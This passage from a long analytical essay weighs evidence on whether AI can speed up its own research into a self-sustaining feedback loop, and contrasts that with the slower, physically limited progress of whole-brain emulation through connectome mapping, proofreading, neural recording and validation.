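This spending provides another check on the calibration, because better models add more to research when a company runs more of them. By older estimates, one index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same model. If running AI researchers accounts for a tenth of research spending, each point then adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI by the higher estimate, and essentially all of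 it by the lower. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on this share, but think it is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

Some evidence concerns the quality of AI's research rather than its quantity. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This suggests that AI is improving at choosing what to do, an ability people often expect AI to acquire last. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

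To measure what spending on AI research buys, METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with the competitors, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run on one task. Still, it illustrates how AI could greatly speed up research for a while without changing how far the research eventually gets, by quickly finding the easy improvements and then adding little.

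### What if AI did all the research?

These estimates concern a period when people still do much of the work. Full automation would strengthen the feedback loop. If AI did all the research, making models twice as efficient to run would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress kept accelerating on its own would then depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find.

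Davidson and colleagues express this difficulty as an exponent, which they put at about 0.2 for chips, 1 for software and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. This means that after a technology doubles, the same research effort makes it grow at only 87 per cent of its former rate for chips, 50 per cent for software and 12 per cent for the whole economy. In fully automated software research, doubling the number of AI researchers would exactly offset this halving. Software would then grow at a constant rate, which puts the field right on the threshold. Because ideas for better chips run out so slowly, even a small contribution from better chips could push it over.

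Other estimates lie on both sides of the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, in three areas of AI. Their central figures range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1. But the 90 per cent intervals for two of the three areas include values below 1, and one of these runs from 0.38 to 2.71. A separate study found 0.83 for computer chess.

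If the central figures held and nothing else got in the way, each doubling of software would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of four and a half months and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The central figures may be too high, however. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains credited to better software may have required more chips. They also rely on counts of published researchers in each area as the measure of research effort, which misses advances that came from neighbouring fields. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would raise them.

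Standard models also assume that research can always use more workers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched human experts at today's running costs, a leading company would already have enough chips to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas companies now employ thousands. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. If each discovery depends on the last, a million researchers may be little faster than a thousand. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but possibly a later one.

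Tadepalli questions another standard assumption, that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli's model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (capability) from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power (efficiency). If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to people would hold up progress. If only capability improved, a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. So acceleration can sustain itself only if the returns to research are above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

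Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff and gets a return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Capability is harder to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 50 per cent success, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better algorithms, and infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Together these figures give a return of 3.45, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60 per cent estimate is a weak point because METR's tasks may not resemble the mix of work in an AI laboratory.

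When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for identifying which factors matter most. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of them, and knowing its growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, more than knowing all the model's other inputs combined.

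### Does computing power hold AI research back?

A defender of emulation could object that AI research, like neuroscience, has slow physical steps. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. Tadepalli's model does not include this limit, because it covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments.

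Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how companies respond when wages rise relative to the cost of computing. If a company then uses much more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes, but if it barely changes the mix, it probably needs both. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is above 1, plentiful AI researchers could make up for fixed computing power. If it is below 1, research would soon reach a ceiling unless each discovery also made the next one proportionally easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

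The first model uses computing power as the input. Over the decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more of it per employee. From this, the model estimates an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58, at which a software-only explosion would be possible.

Their second model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Although computing became cheaper, those runs grew so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that they could not use people instead. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

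The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, clever researchers can save computing power by testing ideas in small models. Researchers already use small training runs to predict some properties of larger ones, but other improvements may only turn out to help at full size. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage is not enough to avoid a ceiling on research. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many, but they would still reach the same kind of ceiling later. To avoid it, they would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

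The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong fraction would not affect either elasticity if the true fraction had stayed constant, but if it changed, the second result could be badly wrong, because the assumption determines how many large experiments a company can run.

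Computing power may also limit the gains from better algorithms after researchers find them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when trained with a lot of computing power but much smaller gains with less. If this is typical, a burst of new algorithms on a fixed number of chips would improve models less than past trends suggest. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, once computing power becomes the limit, further improvements in algorithms don't raise capability at all.

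That pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies with rapidly growing supplies of chips had good reason to seek algorithms that work well at large scale rather than ones that get more out of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might seek algorithms that improve small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such improvements there are to find.

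The delay in Burtsev's model is also hard to remove. According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can last three months or more, although companies can improve a model after its main training without starting again. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that AI progress can grow without limit by a definite date only if this delay shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't, progress could still become faster than any exponential.

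### How much of premise 1 is established?

Premise 1, that AI speeds up AI research, is well supported, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Published evidence does not show that the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect of an intelligence explosion very seriously, agree that productivity gains have not reached that threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Forethought estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, about a 50 per cent chance that software progress alone could sustain acceleration after automation.

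If research goes twice as fast when effort doubles, 9 per cent per index point corresponds to a value of about 0.56 for the exponent *p*, whose critical value is 1. Adjusting for salaries reduces *p* to about 0.2. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their effort less than doubles the speed, both values rise but stay below 1.

A loop below the threshold can still give AI a large advantage over emulation. Suppose a company permanently doubled its research inputs other than AI. Without help from AI, its algorithms would eventually be twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If each doubling led to another 0.56 of a doubling, that gain would lead to a further 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings, which would make the algorithms nearly five times as efficient. With the adjustment for salaries, they would end up only about 2.3 times as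 efficient. AI companies have been roughly tripling their research inputs every year, so even a fairly weak loop has a lot of growth to amplify.

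## How much can AI speed up the work that emulation needs?

Premise 2 is that AI speeds up neuroscience less than it speeds up AI research, because so much of neuroscience is physical work. How much less depends on the stage of the work. For example, AI has transformed neuron tracing but has hardly changed tissue preparation.

### Mapping a brain

AI does little to speed up tissue preparation, the first step in a mapping project. Before technicians can image a mouse brain with electron microscopes, they have to stain nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly with osmium and slice it without losing any. *The mind of a mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020) lists both among the problems the field has yet to solve. AI might suggest a better staining recipe, but someone still has to try it on tissue and wait. The main alternative to electron microscopy is expansion microscopy, which swells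 the tissue in a gel to as much as twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can make out synapses. It also involves waiting, because gels have to set and antibodies have to soak in.

Imaging is slow too. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome, estimates that mapping a complete mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, according to Schons. Computing can help only modestly, because most of the imaging time is spent running the microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues hope that AI will improve decisions about what to image, and they report that AI-based compression can shrink the resulting files up to 128-fold. Compression matters because storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, according to *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian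 brains* (Payne, 2024). *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the human brain at about 2,400 times the volume of the mouse brain, so imaging it in five years at the same pace would take about 48,000 microscopes.

AI has made its biggest contribution to the next step, tracing neurons through the images. Researchers traced the first worm map by hand, and it cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, thanks to faster microscopes as well as AI. Sebastian Seung co-led the team that mapped a female fly's brain in 2024. In UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, he says reconstructing the entire wiring diagram by hand would have been impossible.

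The software still breaks neurons into pieces and fuses separate neurons together. Proofreaders spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting such errors in the map of the female fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg et al., 2025) estimates that 29 proofreaders spent 44 person-years over three years on the male fly's brain and nerve cord. Both figures come to about half an hour per neuron, so the labour per neuron did not fall, though the two teams may have worked to different standards. A mouse neuron is much larger and can take 40 hours or more. Proofreaders had made over a million corrections to the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse brain by September 2024, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, and most of the neurons were still unfinished.

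AI can now do part of the proofreading as well. *RoboEM* (2024) describes a program that follows each nerve fibre along its centre line and repairs false breaks 3.5 times as effectively as a leading earlier method. PATHFINDER, which Google released in 2025, was trained on thousands of verified neurons and scores how plausible the shape would be if two fragments were joined. Schons reports that PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

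Yet people who work on this problem still describe proofreading as the main obstacle. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) called it the current bottleneck, and *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) calls it the rate-limiting step a year after PATHFINDER's release. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain wrote that checking and annotating a fly map still takes years of human effort. These statements don't contradict the 80-fold figure, which estimates how much work PATHFINDER would save on a whole mouse brain. Nobody has finished such a map yet, so the saving hasn't been shown in practice.

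Teams could also reduce the labour without better tracing software by judging when to stop proofreading. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) found that some simple measures of the whole network level off as corrections accumulate, so a team can estimate when it has done enough. This could save a lot of work in ordinary neuroscience, but it may save less in emulation, because a particular animal's memories could depend on connections that barely affect these measures.

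The other approach makes neurons easier to tell apart. Payne's organisation, the non-profit E11 Bio, gets each neuron to produce a combination of proteins that shows up as a colour under a light microscope. With 18 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations, far fewer than the mouse's 70 million neurons, but two neurons can share a colour if they never come close enough to be confused. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report more accurate tracing in a pilot study of mouse hippocampus. The method saves human labour partly by adding laboratory work, since technicians have to stain and image the same tissue repeatedly to read all the colours.

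### The limit on the total

If AI makes one part of a project extremely fast, the other parts limit what the project gains. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time or money, and that AI cannot speed up a fraction *f* of it. If AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, the whole project takes

*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*

However large *s* becomes, the project still takes at least a fraction *f* of its original time, so it can never go more than 1/*f* times as fast. If a tenth of the work is fixed, for example, the limit is tenfold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

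The Wellcome estimate shows how imaging costs limit the savings from automating proofreading. Schons gives its costs as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, or $14.25 billion in total at the midpoints. Cutting the cost of proofreading 80-fold would reduce it from $14 billion to $175 million and bring the total down to $425 million, about a 33-fold reduction. If AI then made proofreading perfect and free, the $250 million for imaging would remain, so the total would fall only by a further factor of 1.7.

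This calculation leaves out the cost of lining up the images and running the tracing software, which Payne's version of the same estimate puts at $400 million a year for two years. With that $800 million included, the 80-fold cut makes the map only about 12 times cheaper, and free proofreading would reduce the cost by a further factor of less than 1.2.

The 80-fold cut also needs checking, because it depends on what PATHFINDER is compared with. Schons says the tool can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's work, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. Google Research's figures imply nearly the same total. Training its system on artificial neurons reduced errors by 4.4 per cent, which it says would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors,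 the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years. Wellcome put the labour at roughly 100,000 person-years before these tools, so the cut from its estimate is about 27-fold. The 80-fold figure apparently starts from a higher estimate of the labour required by the old methods.

The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Items included | Cut in proofreading | Total before | Total after | Times cheaper | Times cheaper if proofreading were free |
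|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging, proofreading | 80-fold | $14.25 billion | $0.43 billion | 33.5 | 57 |
| Imaging, proofreading | 27-fold | $14.25 billion | $0.77 billion | 18.5 | 57 |
| Also alignment and tracing | 80-fold | $15.05 billion | $1.23 billion | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Also alignment and tracing | 27-fold | $15.05 billion | $1.57 billion | 9.6 | 14.3 |

In every row, AI that already exists would make the map roughly ten times cheaper or better, if it works as well on a whole brain as its developers expect. The remaining gains from proofreading are much smaller. The next improvement in AI therefore does less for neuroscience than the last, which corresponds to a falling ψ in the equations for two fields.

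The limit in the last column can change, because alignment and tracing are done by software. Payne expects more efficient programs to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper, and light microscopes to match electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. The saving on microscopes would reduce *f*, but it would come from better chemistry and optics, so AI would be responsible for it only if it had helped invent them.

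These figures are all costs, which can fall by a much larger factor than the time a project takes. Wellcome expected the whole map to take up to 17 years. If everything except imaging, including proofreading, took no time, the map would still take five years. That is at most 3.4 times faster, even though the map would cost 57 times less. A project with more money could buy 40 microscopes instead of 20 and halve the imaging time, so how fast mapping can go depends heavily on the budget.

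### Recording, modelling and checking

Extra money speeds up recording brain activity less than it speeds up imaging brain tissue. Chemically fixed tissue keeps for years, so researchers can divide a dead brain among as many microscopes as they can afford. But they have to record a living brain all at once, inside an animal they must not injure too badly.

Schons assumes that an emulation needs 200 readings a second from each neuron, or 14 billion a second for a mouse. The biggest recordings take about 20 a second from each of a million neurons, or 20 million in all. That is 700 times too few for a mouse and 860,000 times too few for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. At that pace, recordings would reach the rate needed for a mouse in about 24 years, but the researchers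 do not expect the trend to last that long. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and light scatters before it reaches neurons deep in the brain.

AI can still help by separating the signals of neighbouring neurons and following cells as an animal moves. No current algorithm can follow a crawling worm through all its coils and twists, so better AI might allow recordings that are impossible today. It could also use patterns in other recordings to fill some gaps. But it cannot recover details that never reached the detector, or record an hour of a mouse's life in less than an hour.

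Fitting the model happens entirely on computers, so AI could help enormously. Modellers already tune artificial neurons with automatic differentiation, the technique that lets AI developers adjust billions of parameters at once. But faster tuning soon runs into a shortage of data, because many different settings can reproduce the same recording. To choose between them, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off in a live animal and see what changes. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, also concludes from the failure to emulate the worm that more data is needed. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, he proposes adding the chemistry of each connection to the wiring diagram, along with recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

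Researchers may be able to avoid whole-brain recording. If they could learn from small animals how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its activity, they could apply the same rules to a mouse or human brain that they had only scanned. Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons both favour this plan, though Schons calls it speculative. It is probably AI's best chance of making a large difference to emulation, because machine learning is good at finding patterns in large datasets. It would also remove a physical step, the recording, instead of speeding up the steps around it. But researchers would need the small-animal data first, and the plan might fail if mammals have kinds of neurons that behave unlike any in a fish or a fly.

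Finally, researchers have to check the finished model against real animals. Showing that it learns over a month as a mouse does requires watching mice for a month. A laboratory can watch many mice at once and use software to score the videos, but neither shortens the month of observation. The field also has no standard tests yet. Zanichelli and colleagues want them to cover behaviour and responses to deliberate interference, as well as predictions of neural activity. Such tests would require more animal experiments.

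### How long does each experiment take?

Research proceeds in rounds, because the result of one experiment often determines the next. The small language model in the NanoGPT competition trains in a few minutes. At five minutes per run, a team can do nearly 300 runs a day, one after another. Neurons grown in culture take one to three months to mature before they are ready for experiments. At two months per round, a laboratory gets six rounds a year. It can run thousands of cultures side by side to get more results per round, but any experiment that depends on those results has to wait for the next round.

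The gap isn't always so wide. The largest AI training runs last about as long as a batch of neurons takes to mature, and some animal experiments are quick. A worm grows up in about three days, and researchers commonly record neural activity in zebrafish that are about a week old. But AI researchers can often learn something useful from a tiny model before they commit to a large one. Neuroscientists can start with small animals for the same reason, but the methods they use often don't work in other species. Schons points out that a technique may need genetic tools that exist in only one species, transparent tissue, or an animal that tolerates being held still.

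Waiting also limits what AI can gain by thinking faster. Suppose each round takes two months of growing cells and four months of planning, analysis and discussion. If AI did all but the growing instantly, each round would take two months instead of six, and the research would go three times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to reduce the number of rounds.

AI may be able to spare neuroscientists many failed experiments. The team that recorded a larval zebrafish and then mapped the same animal's brain succeeded after hundreds of attempts, in a project that began in 2019 and cost more than $10 million. If AI could have predicted most of the failures, it would have saved far more time than any faster microscope. It is hard to say how many it could have predicted, because some failures come from mistakes that a careful reader of the literature would have caught, and others from properties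 of the tissue that nobody knew about until they tried.

### Why the rules of learning are hard to measure

To remember a conversation or learn a skill, an emulation needs the rules for how synapses strengthen or weaken over hours and days, and how new ones form. Discovering these rules may be the hardest part of emulation to speed up.

To learn such a rule directly, researchers would examine the same synapse in detail before and after the animal has some experience. They can't do this with the best imaging methods, electron and expansion microscopy, because both destroy the tissue. Microscopes that work on living brains can follow some synapses over time but miss most of the molecules that control how synapses change. Researchers can watch neurons in culture more closely, but those neurons have grown without a body or anything to learn.

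Results from cell culture may therefore be misleading. The best-known rule for how connections between neurons change, from the psychologist Donald Hebb, is roughly that neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. The Transmitter summarises a study of living mice in which connections in the hippocampus changed in ways that Hebb's rule does not explain as the mice learned to find their way around a virtual environment.

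Researchers could compare many animals instead of scanning one twice. They might train a hundred mice, scan some after an hour and others after a day, and work out the average change. But the mice start with different wiring, so it would be hard to tell what learning had changed at any particular synapse. Drugs, hormones and sleep also affect how synapses change, and each factor multiplies the number of conditions to test. AI could choose those conditions well and find patterns that people would miss, but someone would still have to raise the animals.

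Simulation might replace some of the animal work. In principle, a computer could follow the molecules inside a synapse and derive the rules from chemistry. Simulating ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single synapse now takes a powerful computer days, while learning happens over minutes to days and involves many pathways. AI might find better algorithms, which could make these simulations much faster. Researchers would still have to measure the chemical constants that go into the simulation and check its results in real neurons.

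### The case for a large speed-up

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made the best-known argument for optimism in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, into five to ten. He accepted that processes in cells and animals can't be hurried, but argued that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, that give researchers new ways to measure or change living things. He thought many of these could have come years earlier if more talented people had been looking for them.

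If a fraction *f* of the time goes on steps that AI cannot shorten, AI can speed up a fixed list of tasks by at most 1/*f*, so a tenfold speed-up is possible only if *f* is at most a tenth. A new method is a good answer to this limit because it changes the list. Expansion microscopy, for example, was first reported in 2015 and relies on polymers similar to the absorbent material in nappies. If the ingredients were that ordinary, a better search might have found the method sooner. Schons says that he found emulation absurd when he read Wellcome's figures in 2023, but now sees a path to a map of the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

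Of the three advances that changed his mind, however, only PATHFINDER is an AI system. People invented the other two, expansion microscopy and protein barcodes, at the laboratory bench. These inventions show that *f* can fall quickly, but they are weak evidence that AI will make it fall. Amodei's argument depends on AI producing inventions like these much faster than people do, and then getting them to work on real tissue.

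Schons doubts the second part. He stresses that the field depends on practical knowledge that people gain over years of lab work, and that a new observation could suddenly make the task much larger. Modellers might discover, for instance, that they need hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron instead of a few. Better AI could help them discover this sooner, which would be useful but would make emulation look further away.

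Amodei thought that uploading a mind was almost certainly possible in principle, but that even with powerful AI it would probably take longer than the five to ten years in his forecast. So one can accept his optimism about neuroscience, including treatments for mental illness, without expecting emulation to come as soon. A drug can work before anyone fully understands the circuit it acts on, but an emulation has to get many details right at once.

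Forecasts for the mouse map still differ widely. In December 2024, Payne predicted that it could cost a hundredth as much within five years, with E11 Bio handling about ten times more tissue each year. Payne was announcing the technology meant to achieve this, so the forecast was also promotional. Wellcome recommended a target of 10 to 15 years in 2023, and the McGovern Institute's more recent article still gives the same range.

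### What evidence would settle it?

The next fly map would be a good test of AI proofreading, because the last two provide a baseline of half an hour per neuron. If the 27-fold saving applied to flies, a map like the male fly's would need under two person-years of proofreading instead of 44. Schons expects further fly maps to cost a few hundred thousand dollars once proofreading is largely automatic, compared with nearly $17 million at the recent price of $100 per neuron.

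Mouse tissue will provide a harder test. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Proofreading all of it would take more than 3,000 person-years at Wellcome's rate and about 120 at PATHFINDER's. These predictions differ so much that even a rough count of the hours worked would show which is closer. How long the project takes would matter as much as its labour costs, because AI that made proofreading cheaper would not bring emulation much nearer if the finished map still took as long as before.

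Success at mapping would be only weak evidence that AI can speed up the stages that involve living animals. For recording, one sign of a speed-up would be data rates beginning to double faster than every two and a half years. A more informative test would be to give a model the wiring and molecules of an animal that was not in its training data and have it predict that animal's neural activity, including what happens when researchers silence particular neurons. If such predictions worked in fish and then in parts of the mouse brain, researchers might be able to skip most of the recording that now looks impossible, and a large speed-up would become much more plausible. If the predictions kept failing despite better AI and more wiring maps, emulation would have to wait for new ways to record from living brains.

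## Does neuroscience have feedback loops of its own?

Neuroscience could keep pace with AI, despite its slow physical steps, if its advances sped up its later work. Premise 3 is that they do not. Read literally, the premise is already false, because connectomics teams use corrected maps to train software that makes further mapping easier. But this feedback loop may still be too weak to matter, and part of its strength comes from AI rather than from neuroscience.

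### Corrected maps as training data

When proofreaders correct a traced neuron, the correction can be used to train tracing software. Better software makes fewer mistakes, so the next map should need less correcting. Huang and colleagues note that, until recently, developers did not typically train their software on these corrections, even though there were about three million for the female fly's brain alone. This may be one reason why proofreading took as long per neuron on the male fly as on the female.

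Huang and colleagues tried using proofreaders' decisions on the male fly as feedback. They trained a neural network on 40,000 judgements of whether two fragments belonged to the same neuron, then tested it on 20,000 others. Only a fifth of the suggested joins in the test were correct. The network found 90 per cent of the correct joins, and 90 per cent of the joins it picked were right. A proofreader who checked only its picks would therefore look at a fifth of the suggestions and still find nine tenths of the correct joins.

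The team then ran the network on a million small loose fragments. It attached 200,000 of them to neurons, with an expected error rate below 3 per cent. A proofreader gets through about 200 such fragments a day, so attaching them by hand would have taken one person about four years. The 40,000 training decisions were easier, and even at the same pace they would have taken less than a year. The gain was large relative to the training effort, but the team would otherwise have skipped these fragments, and attaching them raised the completeness of the map by only 1.3 percentage points. The fragments also came from the same brain as the training data, and Huang and colleagues left it to later work to test whether corrections from one brain help with another.

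Proofreaders who correct a fly map also make the first map of another species somewhat easier. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a dataset that Brown and colleagues had compiled from more than 700,000 expert decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. After training on mouse and fly alone, the best general-purpose models correctly judged 83 per cent of possible split errors (one neuron broken in two) in human tissue and 88 per cent in zebrafish. For possible merge errors (two neurons fused), they scored 77 and 83 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

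Each additional correction helps less, however. Li and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, on 12,000 decisions and, in a separate run, on about 532,000. With the smaller set, the model got 11 per cent of split-error questions and 21 per cent of merge-error questions wrong, averaged over mouse and fly. With the larger set, it got 5 and 9 per cent wrong. Forty-four times as much data cut errors by a little more than half, or about 14 per cent per doubling. This figure is rough because the two runs used different tests and the larger run covered all four species.

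Doubling the data lowers the cost of a map by even less than it lowers errors. If proofreading time falls in proportion to errors, each doubling cuts that time by 14 per cent. With current AI, proofreading would make up about a third of the cost of a mouse map, so the whole map would become only about 5 per cent cheaper. To save another 5 per cent, the field would have to double its data again. This loop scores below 0.1 on Forethought's measure *r*, and it would have to score above 1 to sustain its own acceleration.

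Better software also leaves fewer mistakes to correct, so each map adds less training data of this kind. Researchers can partly make up for this by getting more out of the data they have. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a program that learned from 1,795 verified mouse axons to generate millions of artificial ones, which experts could not tell apart from real fragments. These are the artificial neurons that cut PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4 per cent, a small gain from a new technique.

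PATHFINDER itself was a much larger advance. Its developers report that it makes about a tenth as many errors in tracing mouse axons as the best earlier method. Neuroscience's verified tracings and a new design both contributed to this improvement, but nobody has published how much each added.

### How much of this is really AI's contribution?

Without training on brain images, even leading AI models are poor proofreaders. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 answered 57 to 73 per cent of the neuron questions correctly when Li and colleagues gave them no examples. Much smaller open models did far better after training on 12,000 decisions. Progress in general AI has so far not made neuroscience's own data redundant.

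On mouse and fly tissue, small networks designed for images did about as well as the general models and cost less to run. But on merge errors in human tissue, the best general model scored 77 per cent and the best small network scored 67 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that the general models had learned something useful from the huge collections of images and text that AI companies trained them on. If so, some of the benefit that a fly map brings to a human map is due to that training.

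When a team saves time by retraining a newer model on older corrections, the saving comes partly from neuroscience's own progress (*q* in the equations for two fields) and partly from AI's (ψ). Someone who credited the entire saving to *q* would overestimate how well neuroscience could keep going if AI stalled.

This loop is also confined to one stage. Software trained on corrected tracings gets better at recognizing neurons, but that doesn't make the signals recorded from a living brain any clearer.

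### Do instruments improve other instruments?

One new tool often makes another possible. Expansion microscopy let researchers replace electron microscopes, which produce only shades of grey, with light microscopes. E11 Bio could then map tissue better by using colour to tell neurons apart.

This chain becomes a loop only if easier mapping speeds up the invention of the next microscope, and it probably does so just slightly. Inventors can check a new method's results against a reliable map, but they spend most of their time on chemistry, optics and trials on real tissue, which a wiring diagram does not shorten.

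A new instrument can interrupt the data loop, because software trained on grey electron microscope images may not work on coloured ones. Huang and colleagues expect their system to adapt. One reason it might is that a neuron's shape and pattern of connections should look similar under any microscope. Adding information about shape and connections improved their results only slightly on fly data, but it may help more when the type of image changes.

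Costs will also fall after the first big project, but this has little to do with feedback. Schons expects the first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars and each later one tens of millions, mainly because the microscopes will already be paid for. That saving happens only once, so the tenth map would cost about as much as the second unless something else improved. A compounding process would make each map cheaper than the one before.

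### Could small emulations replace animal experiments?

Emulations of small animals could do more, because they might help with the live experiments that AI speeds up least. Schons suggests running some experiments on a computer before trying them in animals. A model can also help researchers choose which experiments to run, through the self-correcting loop that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

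Suppose that three models of a zebrafish circuit fit the existing recordings equally well. Researchers could silence each neuron in turn in all three models, find the one whose loss makes the models' predictions differ most, and silence only that neuron in a live fish. One experiment might then replace dozens, so the field would need fewer rounds of experiments, though each would take as long as before.

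Researchers could also use small emulations to decide what to look for in larger brains. For example, they could delete a model's gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons, and see whether its predictions get worse. If they don't, a mouse project might save money by ignoring gap junctions. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend settling such questions in worms, fish and flies before anyone funds a mammal project.

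A model can replace an experiment only if researchers already have reason to trust its prediction, and they gain that trust by doing similar experiments on animals. So emulations would save the most work on circuits that researchers already understand fairly well. A model that leaves out hormones can reveal that hormones matter only by making wrong predictions. Because most current models cannot learn, they cannot replace the slow experiments on how synapses change. Results from a fish may also not apply to a mouse.

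For now this loop is mostly a plan. In March 2025 the team that recorded the larval zebrafish published ZAPBench, a standard test of how well models predict that animal's neural activity. But choosing experiments depends on predicting what happens when someone silences a neuron, which is harder than predicting normal activity. Schons thinks that a well-validated emulation of a fly or young fish could arrive in three to eight years, probably at a cost of around $100 million. If he is right, neuroscientists could start using one as a research tool between 2029 and 2034. That is soon enough to help emulate a mouse, but perhaps too late to affect whether emulation or AGI comes first.

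### Why money compounds in AI but not in emulation

AI companies can sell each model long before they reach AGI. A better model brings in customers, their payments attract investors, and the company spends the money on chips and staff for the next model. Emulation has no similar series of products. A drug company might pay for a mouse emulation that predicted the effects of psychiatric drugs, but Schons estimates that the first convincing one would cost about a billion dollars and arrive some time in the 2030s. Few customers would pay much for an emulated fly. Until there is something to sell, emulation depends on grants and donations.

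The sceptical memo from 2026 estimates that the world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, and probably only a few tens of millions on emulation specifically. Both figures are rough, but AI would still receive thousands of times as much if either were wrong by a factor of two. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on emulation, and no more than about 5,000 when neighbouring fields are included.

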